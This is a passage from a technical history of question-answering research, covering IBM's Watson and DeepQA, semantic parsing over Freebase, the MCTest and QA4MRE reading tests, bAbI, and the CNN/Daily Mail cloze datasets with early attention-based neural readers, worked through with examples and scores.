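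NIST moved the 2008 test out of TREC to a new series, the Text Analysis Conference, which also took over its evaluations of automatic summarisation. The move made some sense, because answering an "Other" question is much like writing a short summary, and Dang had already noted that both evaluations used nugget-like marking. The new conference ran the opinion questions only once. In 2009 it switched to filling a database with facts about people and organisations from news text, which kept some of the old factoid questions in another form.

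NTCIR, a Japanese series of evaluations for Asian languages, also introduced a question-answering task in 2001, and CLEF, its European counterpart, started a multilingual one in 2003.

In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, which NIST commissioned from the research institute RTI International and published in 2010, Rowe, Wood and colleagues estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners had invested in TREC brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. The lower figure covers the organisations that answered the survey, and the higher one extends the result to others in the United States.

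The estimate rests mainly on a survey asking researchers how much TREC's resources had been worth to them. Of the 404 people who replied, 93 were in the United States, and 77 of those had attended a TREC workshop. They knew TREC well and had an obvious reason to value it highly. The estimate covers all of TREC's tracks from 1991 to 2009, most of which dealt with document search, so it does not isolate the value of the question-answering track.

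## Watson and question answering over knowledge bases, 2007–2013

IBM competed at TREC for years with a system called PIQUANT. One of its builders, Prager, noted in 2006 that most teams had developed their question-answering systems at least partly to enter TREC. IBM's research division then wanted a project as famous as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Around 2007 it set out to build a machine that could beat human champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show and a very different test from TREC. IBM named the machine Watson, after the company's founder.

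The team first tried to adapt PIQUANT. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that four people had worked on the system for six years, and that it was among the top three to five at TREC, where it answered about 33 percent of questions correctly. After four weeks of adaptation, it answered 13 percent of 500 randomly chosen *Jeopardy!* clues correctly. Its documents contained the answers to more than 90 percent of the clues, so a lack of text was not the main problem. OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, had answered 45 percent of the 2002 TREC questions correctly using live web search, but it answered less than 15 percent of the clues correctly.

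### How *Jeopardy!* changed the problem

In *Jeopardy!* the host reads a clue, phrased as a statement, and the players respond with a question. For a clue describing a drug that relieves the symptoms of ADD with few side effects, the correct response is "What is Ritalin?" A program can easily add "What is", but working out what the clue asks for can be hard. One clue wanted the northernmost of the four countries with which the United States had no diplomatic relations. A system had to list the four (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea) before it could compare them.

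The clues also called for many more types of answer than the TREC pipelines could handle. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the IBM team found 2,500 different words for the type of answer wanted, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. The 200 most common words covered less than half of the sample. About 12 percent of the clues named no type and at most referred to the answer with a word such as "it" or "this".

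Players also had to decide whether to answer. The first to press the buzzer responds and wins the clue's dollar value if right or loses the same amount if wrong, as Ferrucci and colleagues explain. If p is the probability of being right, the average gain on a $400 clue is 400p − 400(1 − p) = 400(2p − 1), which is positive only if p is above 0.5. This calculation ignores the other players and the state of the game, which Watson also took into account. A player who misjudges p will lose money even with a good memory. TREC had scored systems on their confidence in 2002, but usually they lost nothing by guessing, and they had a week to answer 500 questions. Watson had about three seconds per clue and no access to the web.

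### Precision and the share of clues answered

The IBM team measured the share of clues that a system chose to answer and its precision on those clues. The system answers whenever its confidence is above some threshold. Raising the threshold makes it answer fewer clues, usually with higher precision. Plotting precision against the share of clues answered at every threshold gives a curve.

Suppose two systems can each answer 40 of 100 clues correctly. One has perfect confidence estimates, so it ranks those 40 clues first. If it answers 50 clues, its precision is 80 percent (40/50). The other system's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are right, so it will get about 20 of the 50 clues it picks right, a precision of 40 percent. Both have the same accuracy over all 100 clues, but the first would be a far better contestant.

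To find out what champions could do, the team analysed the winners of nearly 2,000 past games:

| | Share of clues answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, most confident answers only | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, during his 74 wins in a row | 62% | 92% |

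At its 2010 level, Watson would answer about 60 of every 100 clues correctly and 10 incorrectly, and would not attempt the other 30. Comparing these figures with those of human winners favors Watson, because a human winner's share of clues answered includes only those on which that player beat two rivals to the buzzer, while Watson's figures come from laboratory tests with no rivals.

### How DeepQA worked

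IBM called Watson's underlying design DeepQA. A typical TREC system settled on an answer type early and discarded everything else, so one early mistake could be fatal. DeepQA kept many possible answers in play and postponed the choice until it had gathered evidence for each. It went through these steps for a clue such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974":

1. **Analyse the clue.** Several programs parsed the sentence and looked for the words that the answer would replace, here "He", and for any word that gave the type of answer. They also checked whether the clue needed splitting into parts.
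2. **Collect candidates.** Watson searched its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and databases in several ways at once. It took several hundred candidate answers from document titles, names in passages and database entries. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 percent of clues, and Watson had no chance on the rest.
3. **Filter.** Quick checks, such as whether a candidate was the right type of thing, reduced the list to about 100. The others skipped the slower analysis.
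4. **Find evidence.** Watson searched again for each candidate, this time adding the candidate to the words of the clue. The search for "Nixon" found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."
5. **Score the evidence.** More than 50 separate programs, called scorers, each rated some aspect of the evidence. Those that counted shared words or compared word sequences gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score. A scorer that compared grammatical relations favoured Nixon, because the clue asks who received the pardon.
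6. **Merge and rank.** Watson combined different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A statistical model, trained on past clues with known answers, then turned each candidate's scores into one estimate of the probability that it was correct.

Different scorers mattered for different clues. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and a date check ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817. For a clue asking which country shares Chile's longest land border, Bolivia had higher search scores than Argentina because news articles often mentioned a border dispute, but geographical evidence and better-matching passages put Argentina ahead. The model had to learn from past clues how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

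The calculation originally took two hours per clue on one processor. IBM spread it over about 2,500 processor cores, which cut the time to between three and five seconds.

In a 2010 test, DeepQA answered 51 percent of TREC questions without adaptation, and 67 percent after the team added some TREC components and retrained the model. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had both scored below 50 percent. The result suggests that weighing many kinds of evidence was useful beyond *Jeopardy!* clues, though this was only one experiment and the TREC questions were still short and factual.

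### The match of February 2011

Watson played two games against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful champions. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, writes that the match took place at IBM's laboratory in Yorktown, New York, on 14 January 2011. The show broadcast it over three evenings in February. IBM and the producers had agreed to leave out clues that used pictures or sound or needed a spoken explanation from the host.

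| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | $35,734 | $41,413 | $77,147 |
| Jennings | $4,800 | $19,200 | $24,000 |
| Rutter | $10,400 | $11,200 | $21,600 |

The totals come from PBS (2011) and the individual game scores from eWeek, except that eWeek gives Watson $44,131 for the second game, which is inconsistent with the total.

The second game was closer than its final score. Jennings led Watson by $17,000 to $15,073 late in the game, but Watson then gained from the Daily Doubles, hidden clues on which one player bets without competing for the buzzer. Such bets can decide a game, and IBM had used simulated games to prepare for them. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes how these simulations improved Watson's betting, choice of clues and decisions about when to buzz.

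Watson's best-known mistake came in the final round of the first game, when it answered a clue about an American city's airports with Toronto instead of Chicago. Every player has to respond in that round, so Watson could not skip the question when its confidence was low.

Ferrucci wrote that Watson was better than the human experts at answering a broad range of questions. The score is weak evidence for that, because it also depends on bets and on speed at the buzzer. The Los Angeles Times' *'Jeopardy!' challenge, Day 2* (2011) reports that Watson was first to the buzzer 24 times out of 30 in the second broadcast. HPCwire (2011) reports that in the next game Jennings and Rutter sometimes beat Watson to the buzzer even when it had the right response. Nobody recorded how many of the clues Watson answered the two men could also have answered.

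A better measure is how many clues Watson got right, whoever buzzed first. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, cite an analysis by Daniel O'Leary which found that Watson's answer was correct for 75.4 percent of the clues in the match, and for 94.1 percent of those on which it was confident enough to respond. The match had only 122 clues, so the first figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Watson's makers had warned beforehand that a few games would not be a statistically meaningful test of question answering. Still, Watson could answer difficult clues it had never seen, and its answers were usually right when its confidence was high, which was a real achievement in 2011.

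Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, has since surpassed those scores, getting 95 percent of 300 clues broadcast from 2025 onwards right. Noever and McKee ran a much smaller, 9-gigabyte open model on 529,939 clues from 41 years of the show, and it got 67 percent right. The match tested Watson on new clues, and it answered three quarters of them, which contradicts Noever and McKee's claim that Watson would by construction score zero on clues newer than itself.

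### From the quiz to hospitals

IBM hoped to sell the technology to hospitals and call centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Watson wins 'Jeopardy!' finale* (2011). In February 2013 IBM announced the first commercial use, which was to help with decisions about lung cancer treatment at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The health business struggled, and in January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the unit's data and analysis products to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

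Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber suggest that part of the difficulty lay in moving from testing the answerer to serving users. This is plausible, but they offer it only as a possibility, and a business can fail for many reasons unrelated to how a system answers questions.

### Answers from a database of facts

Watson used databases as well as text, but it could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2 percent of clues. Other researchers concentrated on databases, reviving the approach of BASEBALL and LUNAR on a far larger scale. They used knowledge bases, which store facts as triples of a thing, a property and a value, such as ⟨Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu⟩.

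One of the largest was Freebase, which anyone could edit. In *Freebase*, Bollacker, Paritosh and colleagues (2008) counted more than 125 million entries and 7,000 properties. By 2013 Freebase had 596 million facts about 41 million things, with 19,000 properties. No team could write a dictionary by hand for a knowledge base this large, the way LUNAR's builders had for moon rocks.

Berant, Chou and colleagues (2013), in *Semantic Parsing on Freebase from Question-Answer Pairs*, built a system at Stanford that learned much of the dictionary. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. Their paper works through a short form of "Where was Barack Obama born?", the question from which they began collecting their dataset, WebQuestions:

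1. The system maps "Obama" to the Freebase entry BarackObama, "born" to the property PeopleBornHere, and "where" to the type Location. It skips "was".
2. It joins the property to the person. PeopleBornHere.BarackObama means every place whose list of people born there includes Obama.
3. It keeps only the results that are locations, which gives the full query Type.Location ⊓ PeopleBornHere.BarackObama. The symbol ⊓ means "in both sets".
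4. It converts this into a database query and runs it on Freebase, which returns Honolulu.

The system learned which phrases matched which properties by comparing 15 million statements from web pages with Freebase. If many pairs of names linked by "born in" on the web also appeared under PlaceOfBirth, the phrase and the property probably matched. For vague words such as "go" in "Which college did Obama go to?", the system tried properties that could connect a person to a university, and found Education.

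The system usually produced many possible queries and gave each a probability proportional to exp(φ · θ), where φ is a list of the query's features and θ the learned weights. Training increased the total probability of the queries that returned the right answer. Annotators therefore only had to supply answers, not queries, which take expertise to write. But a wrong query can return the right answer by accident. If someone died in the town where they were born, for example, a query for their place of death would return the right answer to a question about their birthplace.

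### How WebQuestions was made

Berant and colleagues collected a million questions from Google's search suggestions and sent a random 100,000 to paid crowd workers. The workers chose an answer from the Freebase page about the person or thing in the question, or marked the question as unanswerable from Freebase. At least two workers gave the same response to only 6,642 questions, and the finished dataset has 5,810.

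The system scored 31.4 percent on the WebQuestions test set, and a simpler version scored 26.9 percent. On an earlier set of 917 questions, which Qingqing Cai and Alexander Yates had built around Freebase's properties, it scored 62 percent. That set came with a hand-made list of 1,100 names, while WebQuestions required the system to choose among all 41 million entries, 231 of which matched "United States".

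The questions in WebQuestions came from people's searches, but the answers depended on what the Freebase page displayed. The full answer to a question about the actor Taylor Lautner's films had 17 entries, but the page showed only 10. A system that returned all 17 would have an F1 of only 0.74, from a precision of 10/17 and a recall of 1. Workers answered that James Madison was most famous for being President of the United States, because writing the Bill of Rights was not a choice on the page.

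The test is also a poor measure of how many real questions a knowledge base can answer, because the method filtered out most questions that Freebase could not answer. Some of the other 93,000 questions must have dropped out because workers disagreed, so the share that Freebase could not answer is unknown.

### Why researchers went back to text

Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, name two limitations of knowledge bases that led researchers back to text. Knowledge bases can be missing facts, so a correct query for someone's birthplace returns nothing if nobody has entered it, even if a newspaper article mentions it. They also have a fixed schema, the list of properties they can record, so adding facts does not help if no property fits the question. For example, one TREC question is why David Koresh asked the FBI for a word processor, and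 hardly anyone would create a property for people's reasons for making such a request.

IBM's figures suggest that this was a serious problem for varied questions. The team looked for Freebase's properties in 20,000 clues and found that no small group of properties dominated. Reliably recognising the most frequent ones would have helped Watson with at most about 25 percent of clues.

Some researchers tried to avoid fixed schemas by extracting triples automatically from web text, using the writer's own phrase as the property. This covered far more relations, but Berant and colleagues point out that the results were noisy and used different names for the same thing, which made it hard to combine facts reliably. Combining facts was the main strength of a curated knowledge base. Berant and colleagues' query language could count the dramas starring Tom Cruise even if no article stated the total.

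Work on knowledge bases continued alongside the return to text. *Question Answering over Curated and Open Web Sources* (Saha Roy, 2020) describes systems that used both, for example by taking candidate answers from a knowledge base and looking for evidence in Wikipedia.

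## MCTest and multiple-choice stories, 2013–2016

Most of the systems described so far relied on facts repeated across many documents or entered in a database. *MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013), a test published by Microsoft researchers, provided neither kind of help. The researchers wanted to measure how well a program understands a text on any subject, using a score that a computer could calculate. Like Deep Read in 1999, MCTest used children's stories, but the researchers paid people to write new ones.

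### The design

MCTest has 660 short stories, each with four questions. Each question has four options, one of them correct. Because the stories are fiction, a program cannot look up the answers in an encyclopedia and has to find them in the story. Writers could choose any subject, such as spaceships, cowboys or a school dance. But apart from names, they could use only about 8,000 words that a seven-year-old is likely to know, so a program would not need to understand politics or technology.

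Multiple choice made scoring automatic. It also avoided a problem with Deep Read's task, where people can disagree about which sentence best answers a question. A multiple-choice question can also ask for something the story doesn't state, such as the total number of candies Susan ate.

At least two of the four questions about each story had to depend on information from more than one sentence. Richardson and colleagues expected this to make word matching much less effective, and pointed out that standard reading exams generally avoid questions that can be answered from a single sentence.

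Some questions were difficult despite the word list. Smith, Greco and colleagues (2015), in *A Strong Lexical Matching Method for the Machine Comprehension Test*, found one that required working out a probability and another that involved a complex volume calculation.

### Crowdsourcing the stories

MCTest was crowdsourced, meaning that its stories and questions were written by people doing small tasks for pay, in this case on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. WebQuestions also used crowd workers, but only to find answers to existing questions. Richardson and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing to buying school exams because it was easy to expand, brought in many different authors and left no copyright to clear.

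A worker wrote a story of 150 to 300 words, its four questions, and the right and wrong answers. This took a median of 22 minutes and paid $2.50. The software marked in red any word that was not on the list and would not accept the story until the worker replaced it.

The researchers edited the first 160 stories, called MC160, by hand. Two thirds needed at least one correction, usually to the grammar. Editing every story would have been too slow for a larger set, so they changed the process for the next 500, called MC500:

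1. Workers first took a grammar test of 20 sentences, half of them with mistakes such as "The hamster belongs to Sam and I", and needed 80 percent to pass. In a small trial, this raised the average quality of the stories from 3.2 to 4.3 out of 5. It also cut the share about animals from 73 to 30 percent.
2. If the correct answer appeared in the story, at least two of the wrong ones had to appear too. Otherwise a program could simply check which option the story mentioned.
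3. Ten other workers rated each story and answered its questions, for 15 cents each. The researchers discarded raters who got fewer than 80 percent right, including one who had answered 1,056 questions with 29 percent accuracy, close to guessing.
4. One person spent a day checking the 40 stories and 29 questions that the raters had found worst, then removed two stories and repaired 21 questions.

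Each story cost $4, of which $2.50 went to the writer and $1.50 to the raters. The raters answered 96.9 percent of the MC500 questions correctly and 97.7 percent of the MC160 questions. These figures slightly overstate human accuracy, because they exclude the weakest raters and were measured after the researchers had repaired questions that many raters missed.

Crowdsourcing made tests quick and cheap to write, but question writers could still easily borrow the story's words, as in earlier tests. Richardson and colleagues estimated that their method could produce at least 5,000 stories, and promised more if people used the test. The official results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, lists scores only for the original two sets.

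### Working through the baseline

Richardson and colleagues wrote a baseline with two parts, neither of which uses grammar. The first is a sliding window. The program puts the words of the question and one option into a set, then moves a window with as many words as the set along the story. Each word in the window that also belongs to the set scores points, and the option keeps its best window's total. Rare words count for more, according to this formula:

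points for a word = ln(1 + 1 / number of times it occurs in the story)

The second part measures how far the option's words are from the question's words. For each question word that occurs in the story, ignoring very common words such as "the", the program finds the distance to the nearest word of the option. It averages these distances, divides by the length of the story minus one, and subtracts the result from the window score. (The original paper mistakenly described a minimum in place of the average, and the results page corrects this.)

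One story is about James the Turtle, who keeps getting into trouble. He goes to the grocery store, pulls the pudding off the shelves and eats two jars. "Then he walked to the fast food restaurant", where he orders 15 bags of fries, and he heads home without paying. One question is "Where did James go after he went to the grocery store?" The scores work out as follows:

| Option | Window score | Average distance in words | Final score |
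|---|---|---|---|
| a fast food restaurant | 2.76 | 22.8 | 2.63 |
| his room | 2.75 | 38.8 | 2.51 |
| his deck | 2.75 | 46.2 | 2.47 |
| his freezer | 2.75 | 54.0 | 2.42 |

The highest-scoring window is in the same place for all four options, around "He went to the grocery store". "Went", "grocery" and "store" occur once each in the story and score 0.69 each, while "the" occurs eight times and scores 0.12. None of the options' own words are in that window, so the options' scores are almost equal. The correct option is ahead by 0.01 only because it is longer, so its window is wide enough to include one more "he".

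The distance term separates the options. The story has 166 words, so the restaurant's score falls by 22.8/165 = 0.14 and the freezer's by 0.33. The program gets the question right without using the word "after", because stories usually tell events in order and the next place James visits is mentioned close to the last one.

The same method fails on the next question, what James did after he ordered the fries. The correct option, "went home without paying", has a window score of 2.21 because little of it matches the story, which has "headed home" and "didn't pay". Another option, "made up his mind to be a better turtle", scores 5.01 because it copies nine consecutive words from the story's last sentence.

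### Scores on MCTest

The table gives accuracy on the test questions, 240 in MC160 and 600 in MC500. Current language models are far better at reading comprehension than any system listed.

| System | MC160 | MC500 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Sliding window | 58.26% | 54.28% |
| Sliding window with distance | 68.02% | 59.93% |
| The same, with textual entailment | 69.27% | 63.33% |
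| Relations between sentences (2015) | 73.23% | 63.75% |
| Improved word matching with entailment (2015) | 74.27% | 65.96% |
| Alignment of answer and text (2015) | not tested | 67.83% |
| Syntax, frames and word vectors (2015) | 75.27% | 69.94% |
| Neural network (2016) | 74.58% | 71.00% |
| Human raters | 97.7% | 96.9% |

The 2013 paper reported lower scores for the baseline with distance, 66.25 percent on MC160 and 56.67 percent on MC500. Microsoft later gave partial credit for ties instead of flipping a coin, corrected the distance formula and weighted distance about ten times as heavily. Some papers also mix up the two sets. *Query-based Attention CNN for Text Similarity Map* (2017), for example, swaps them when quoting the baseline.

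Textual entailment is the task of deciding whether one text implies another. To answer an MCTest question this way, a program turns the question and each option into a statement, such as "James pulled pudding off of the shelves in the grocery store", and checks which statement the story best supports. Microsoft used an existing entailment program, which did worse than the baseline, but combining the two improved the score.

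Smith and colleagues improved word matching. Their program added up the scores for every window size from 2 to 30 words. It also replaced some pronouns with names and reversed the scoring for questions like "What did James not eat for dinner?" Without entailment, it scored 72.19 percent on MC160 and 62.67 percent on MC500.

The other 2015 systems learned to weigh evidence from the training questions. *Machine Comprehension with Discourse Relations* (Narasimhan and Barzilay, 2015) introduced a model that selected two nearby sentences and predicted how they were related, for example as cause and effect. In one story, Sally puts on her shoes, and in the next sentence she goes outside to walk. To answer why she put on her shoes, the model has to treat the second sentence as the reason for the first. A system by Mrinmaya Sachan and colleagues searched for the best alignment between each question-and-answer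 pair and pieces of the story.

Wang, Bansal and colleagues built the strongest of the 2015 systems, described in *Machine Comprehension with Syntax, Frames, and Semantics*. They added grammatical relations to the baseline's word counts, along with "frames", which describe who did what to whom. Word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, helped the system connect "noodle" with "spaghetti".

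### How far word matching went

On MC500, the baseline with distance closed about half the gap between chance and human accuracy, and the best system three years later closed 64 percent of it. Wang and colleagues' system was built to go beyond counting words but still relied heavily on it. Removing the baseline's features lowered the system's accuracy on development questions from 69.87 to 54.19 percent, while removing either frames or grammar lowered it by only about two points.

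The precautions against word matching partly worked. The baseline scored eight points lower on MC500, where wrong options had to appear in the story, than on MC160, although people found the two sets about equally easy. The rule about multiple sentences had less effect. Wang and colleagues reported that the baseline got 64 percent of MC500's single-sentence questions right and 57 percent of its multiple-sentence questions. They also found that workers had sometimes mislabeled which questions needed multiple sentences.

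Smith and colleagues' program, with entailment, got 66 percent of the MC500 questions right overall, but its accuracy varied widely by question type. It got 81 percent of the "why" questions right. It could not count, and got only 48 percent of the questions about numbers right. It did worst on questions with a negation, at 34 percent, though that figure is rough because there were only 29 of them.

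### Too few questions for neural networks

MC500 has 2,000 questions, of which 1,200 are for training. A neural network has many internal values, called parameters, and needs many examples to set them well. Yin, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Network for Machine Comprehension*, were the first to try a deep network on MCTest without hand-made linguistic features. Their network scored 52.9 percent on MC500, below even the plain sliding window. They also tried two larger networks designed for other tasks, which scored 41.9 and 45.6 percent.

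Trischler, Ye and colleagues (2016), in *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data*, reached 71 percent with a network whose initial parameters made it match words between the story, the question and each option before any training. They called this "training wheels" and reported that training did not work at all without it. The network also compared the question with pairs and triples of neighbouring sentences joined together, which accounted for almost five points. Trischler and colleagues wrote that this imitated reasoning with a heuristic, and concluded that MCTest was too simple, and almost certainly too small, to teach real reasoning.

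Their network was only six questions ahead of Wang and colleagues' system on MC500 and slightly behind on MC160. These results don't show that neural networks were clearly better in 2016, but they do show that one could compete on this little data if its designers built word matching into it first.

Later results also suggest that the size of the training set was the problem. In *Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering*, Liu and Lee (2020) trained BERT, a network that had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, on the 1,200 MC500 training questions, and it scored 64.3 percent. A copy trained on SQuAD, a much larger reading dataset, scored 64.1 percent without any training on MCTest questions.

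### Reading exams at CLEF

CLEF, the European evaluation series, had begun its own reading tests in 2011 under the name QA4MRE (Question Answering for Machine Reading Evaluation). While MCTest required little outside knowledge, QA4MRE gave each team thousands of related documents from which a system could learn what it needed. For example, a text might mention Barack Obama and a question might refer to the first African American president, so the system would need to know that they were the same person.

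*Overview of QA4MRE at CLEF 2012* (Peñas, Hovy and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of 160 questions on 16 documents about AIDS, climate change, Alzheimer's disease, and music and society. Each question had five options, and volunteers translated the documents into several languages. The organisers wrote the questions and reworded them so that systems could not find the answer by counting shared words. The best English entry scored 0.65 and the next best 0.40, while guessing would score 0.20. Questions that required inference were the hardest, with an average score of 0.20.

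A system could decline to answer. The score, called c@1, gives credit for each unanswered question in proportion to the system's overall accuracy:

c@1 = (right + unanswered × right / total) / total

In 2013 the organisers also tested systems on real English exams for admission to Japanese universities. The best system, from Jadavpur University in India, answered 23 of the 46 questions and got 13 right, for a score of (13 + 23 × 13/46) / 46 = 0.42. A system from Japan's National Institute of Informatics answered all 46 and got 16 right, for a score of 0.35. The measure gave partial credit for unanswered questions, so the Jadavpur system scored higher with three fewer correct answers but 20 fewer mistakes. Peñas, Miyao and colleagues (2013) report in *Overview of QA4MRE 2013 Entrance Exams Task* that some teams decided not to enter because the exams were too hard for the technology of the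 time. With so few questions, two or three lucky guesses could change the order of the systems.

### Winograd schemas and bAbI

The Winograd schema challenge used paired questions, such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase, that required knowledge neither the text nor the organisers supplied. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed it in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* as an alternative to the Turing test, assuming that a program would need common sense to choose correctly.

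According to NYU's page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the best entry in a 2016 contest based on the test scored 58 percent, and the organisers awarded no prizes. By 2019, language models trained on large amounts of text and then further trained on similar problems had scored above 90 percent. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped create the test, treat it as beaten in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares it with the Turing test, because programs could exploit weaknesses in either test without having the ability it was meant to measure.

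Weston, Bordes and colleagues at Facebook introduced bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015). They objected that an MCTest question might require several skills at once, so a wrong answer did not show which one was missing. Each bAbI task tests a single skill, such as counting, following a pronoun or combining two facts. In one example, the system reads that John is in the playground and that John picked up the football, and must use both facts to answer where the football is.

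A program generated the stories by simulating a small world, typically with four characters, six places and three objects, and turning events into sentences. The correct answers came from the simulation, and researchers could generate as many training examples as they wanted. Weston and colleagues also released a version with the English words scrambled so that people could not read it. A system that learned only from the examples should do about as well on this version, while one that relied on outside knowledge of English would probably do worse.

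The artificial text had a vocabulary of only about 150 words, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that somebody could write rules that answered such questions perfectly. Weston and colleagues saw passing the tasks as necessary for understanding text, and wanted researchers to try the same system on real text afterwards. MCTest was an obvious candidate, but Smith and colleagues noted that memory networks, the neural networks Facebook had developed on such tasks, needed far more training examples than MCTest had.

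## Fill-in-the-blank datasets and the first neural readers, 2015–2016

MCTest had too few questions to train a large neural network, and paying people to write hundreds of thousands more would have been expensive. In 2015 Karl Moritz Hermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a way to make the questions automatically. The news websites of CNN and the Daily Mail published a few short summary points with each article. A program could turn one of these points into a question by removing a name, which a system then had to find by reading the article.

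A sentence with a gap to fill is a cloze question, a format that Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2016), in *Embracing data abundance*, credit to a 1953 paper by Taylor. Their main argument for such questions is that a program can make a practically unlimited number of them from ordinary text. The two news sets were already far larger than any earlier reading test:

| | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
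| Articles | 93,000 | 220,000 |
| Training questions | 380,298 | 879,450 |
| Test questions | 3,198 | 53,182 |
| Average article length, in words and punctuation marks | 762 | 813 |
| Average number of names to choose from | 26 | 26 |

With the development questions, the total is about 1.4 million, more than 500 times as many as in MCTest.

### Replacing names with markers

A reader may be able to answer a question about the news without the article. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reprints a CNN question in its original wording, and the example below is a shortened version. The right-hand column shows how Hermann's team altered such questions, though the marker numbers here are arbitrary.

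| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Article | A Lamborghini crashed into a guardrail at Walt Disney World Speedway. | a entity3 crashed into a guardrail at entity7. |
| Question | Officials say the driver lost control of a ___ | officials say the driver lost control of a ___ |
| Choices | Lamborghini, Walt Disney World Speedway, Highway Patrol, Florida | entity3, entity7, entity1, entity5 |
| Answer | Lamborghini | entity3 |

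Only one of the original four choices is something a driver could lose control of, so a program that had learned what a Lamborghini is could answer without the article. After the change, the program has to use the article to tell which marker is the car. The markers are also shuffled, so entity3 might be a car in one example and a senator in the next, and nothing a program learns about entity3 in one example applies to the others.

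The precaution seems to have worked. Kaushik and Lipton (2018) found in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* that a neural network scored 77.8 percent on the CNN questions but only 25.6 percent without the real articles.

Replacing names with markers had drawbacks, though. Software had to find the names and work out which words referred to the same person or thing, so that they all got the same marker. Its mistakes could make a question impossible to answer. In one example, the question is about a rapper who cancelled a show for entity280, a student fraternity, but the same fraternity is entity249 in the article. The markers also prevented people from using what they knew about the world, as they do when they read a newspaper.

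### Word vectors, recurrent networks and attention

Hermann's team also built neural networks to answer the questions. These used three components that later reading systems shared.

**Word vectors**, which had already helped one of the MCTest systems, represent each word as a list of numbers, usually 100 to 300 of them. Words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors, so what a network learns about "car" also applies partly to "vehicle". If a program instead gives every word its own code, "car" is as different from "vehicle" as it is from "Tuesday".

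**A recurrent network** combines the vectors of a text in order. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it at each word:

hₜ = tanh(U hₜ₋₁ + V xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the vector of the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous word, and U, V and b contain numbers that the network learns in training. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Since each state depends on the one before, it can carry information about all the words so far. In practice this simple version loses information over long texts, and most systems used more elaborate versions called LSTMs and GRUs, which learn what to keep and what to discard.

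Reading systems usually run one such network from left to right and another from right to left, then join the two states at each word. The vector for "entity3" in the example therefore reflects the words on both sides, including "crashed into a guardrail".

**Attention** came from machine translation. Early translation networks compressed a whole sentence into one state before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. With attention, the network keeps the vectors for all the words, calculates a weight for each based on its relevance at that moment, and takes the weighted average. This is especially useful when only one sentence of an 800-word news article matters to the question.

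### The Attentive Reader

The best known of Hermann's networks was the Attentive Reader. It answers a question in five steps:

1. **Encode the text.** Recurrent networks turn the article into vectors p₁, p₂, and so on, one for each word, and turn the question into a single vector q.
2. **Score each word of the article against the question.** The score is sᵢ = w · tanh(A pᵢ + B q), where A, B and w are learned.
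3. **Turn the scores into weights.** The weight of word i is αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
4. **Average the article.** The result is r = Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ, a single vector that mostly reflects the words with the highest weights.
5. **Choose an answer.** The network combines r and q into g = tanh(C r + D q), and the probability of each possible answer a is proportional to exp(e(a) · g), where e(a) is the answer's own vector.

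Suppose that the article had only three words, with these scores and two-number vectors:

| Word | Score s | exp(s) | Weight α | Vector p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entity3 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| entity7 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| guardrail | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The weighted average is r = 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335), which is closest to the vector of entity3. The training data doesn't label which words should get weight. Training gradually raises the probability of the right answer, and the network learns useful weights because they help with that.

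Averaging word vectors can give the wrong answer when two words deserve the same weight. Kadlec and colleagues give the example of an article in which a UFO is seen above a city in January and again in March, paired with a question about the month of a sighting. The average of the two months' vectors may be closest to the vector for February, which the article never mentions. They confirmed that this happens with one widely used set of word vectors.

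Their network, the Attention Sum Reader, stops after the third step and uses the weights to choose the answer. For each name, it adds up the weights at every place the name appears in the article, then returns the name with the highest total. For example, a name that appears twice with weights of 0.30 and 0.25 is chosen over a name that appears once with 0.40. The network can only produce answers that are in the article, but in these datasets the answer always is. The Attention Sum Reader scored 69.5 percent on CNN, against 63.0 for the Attentive Reader.

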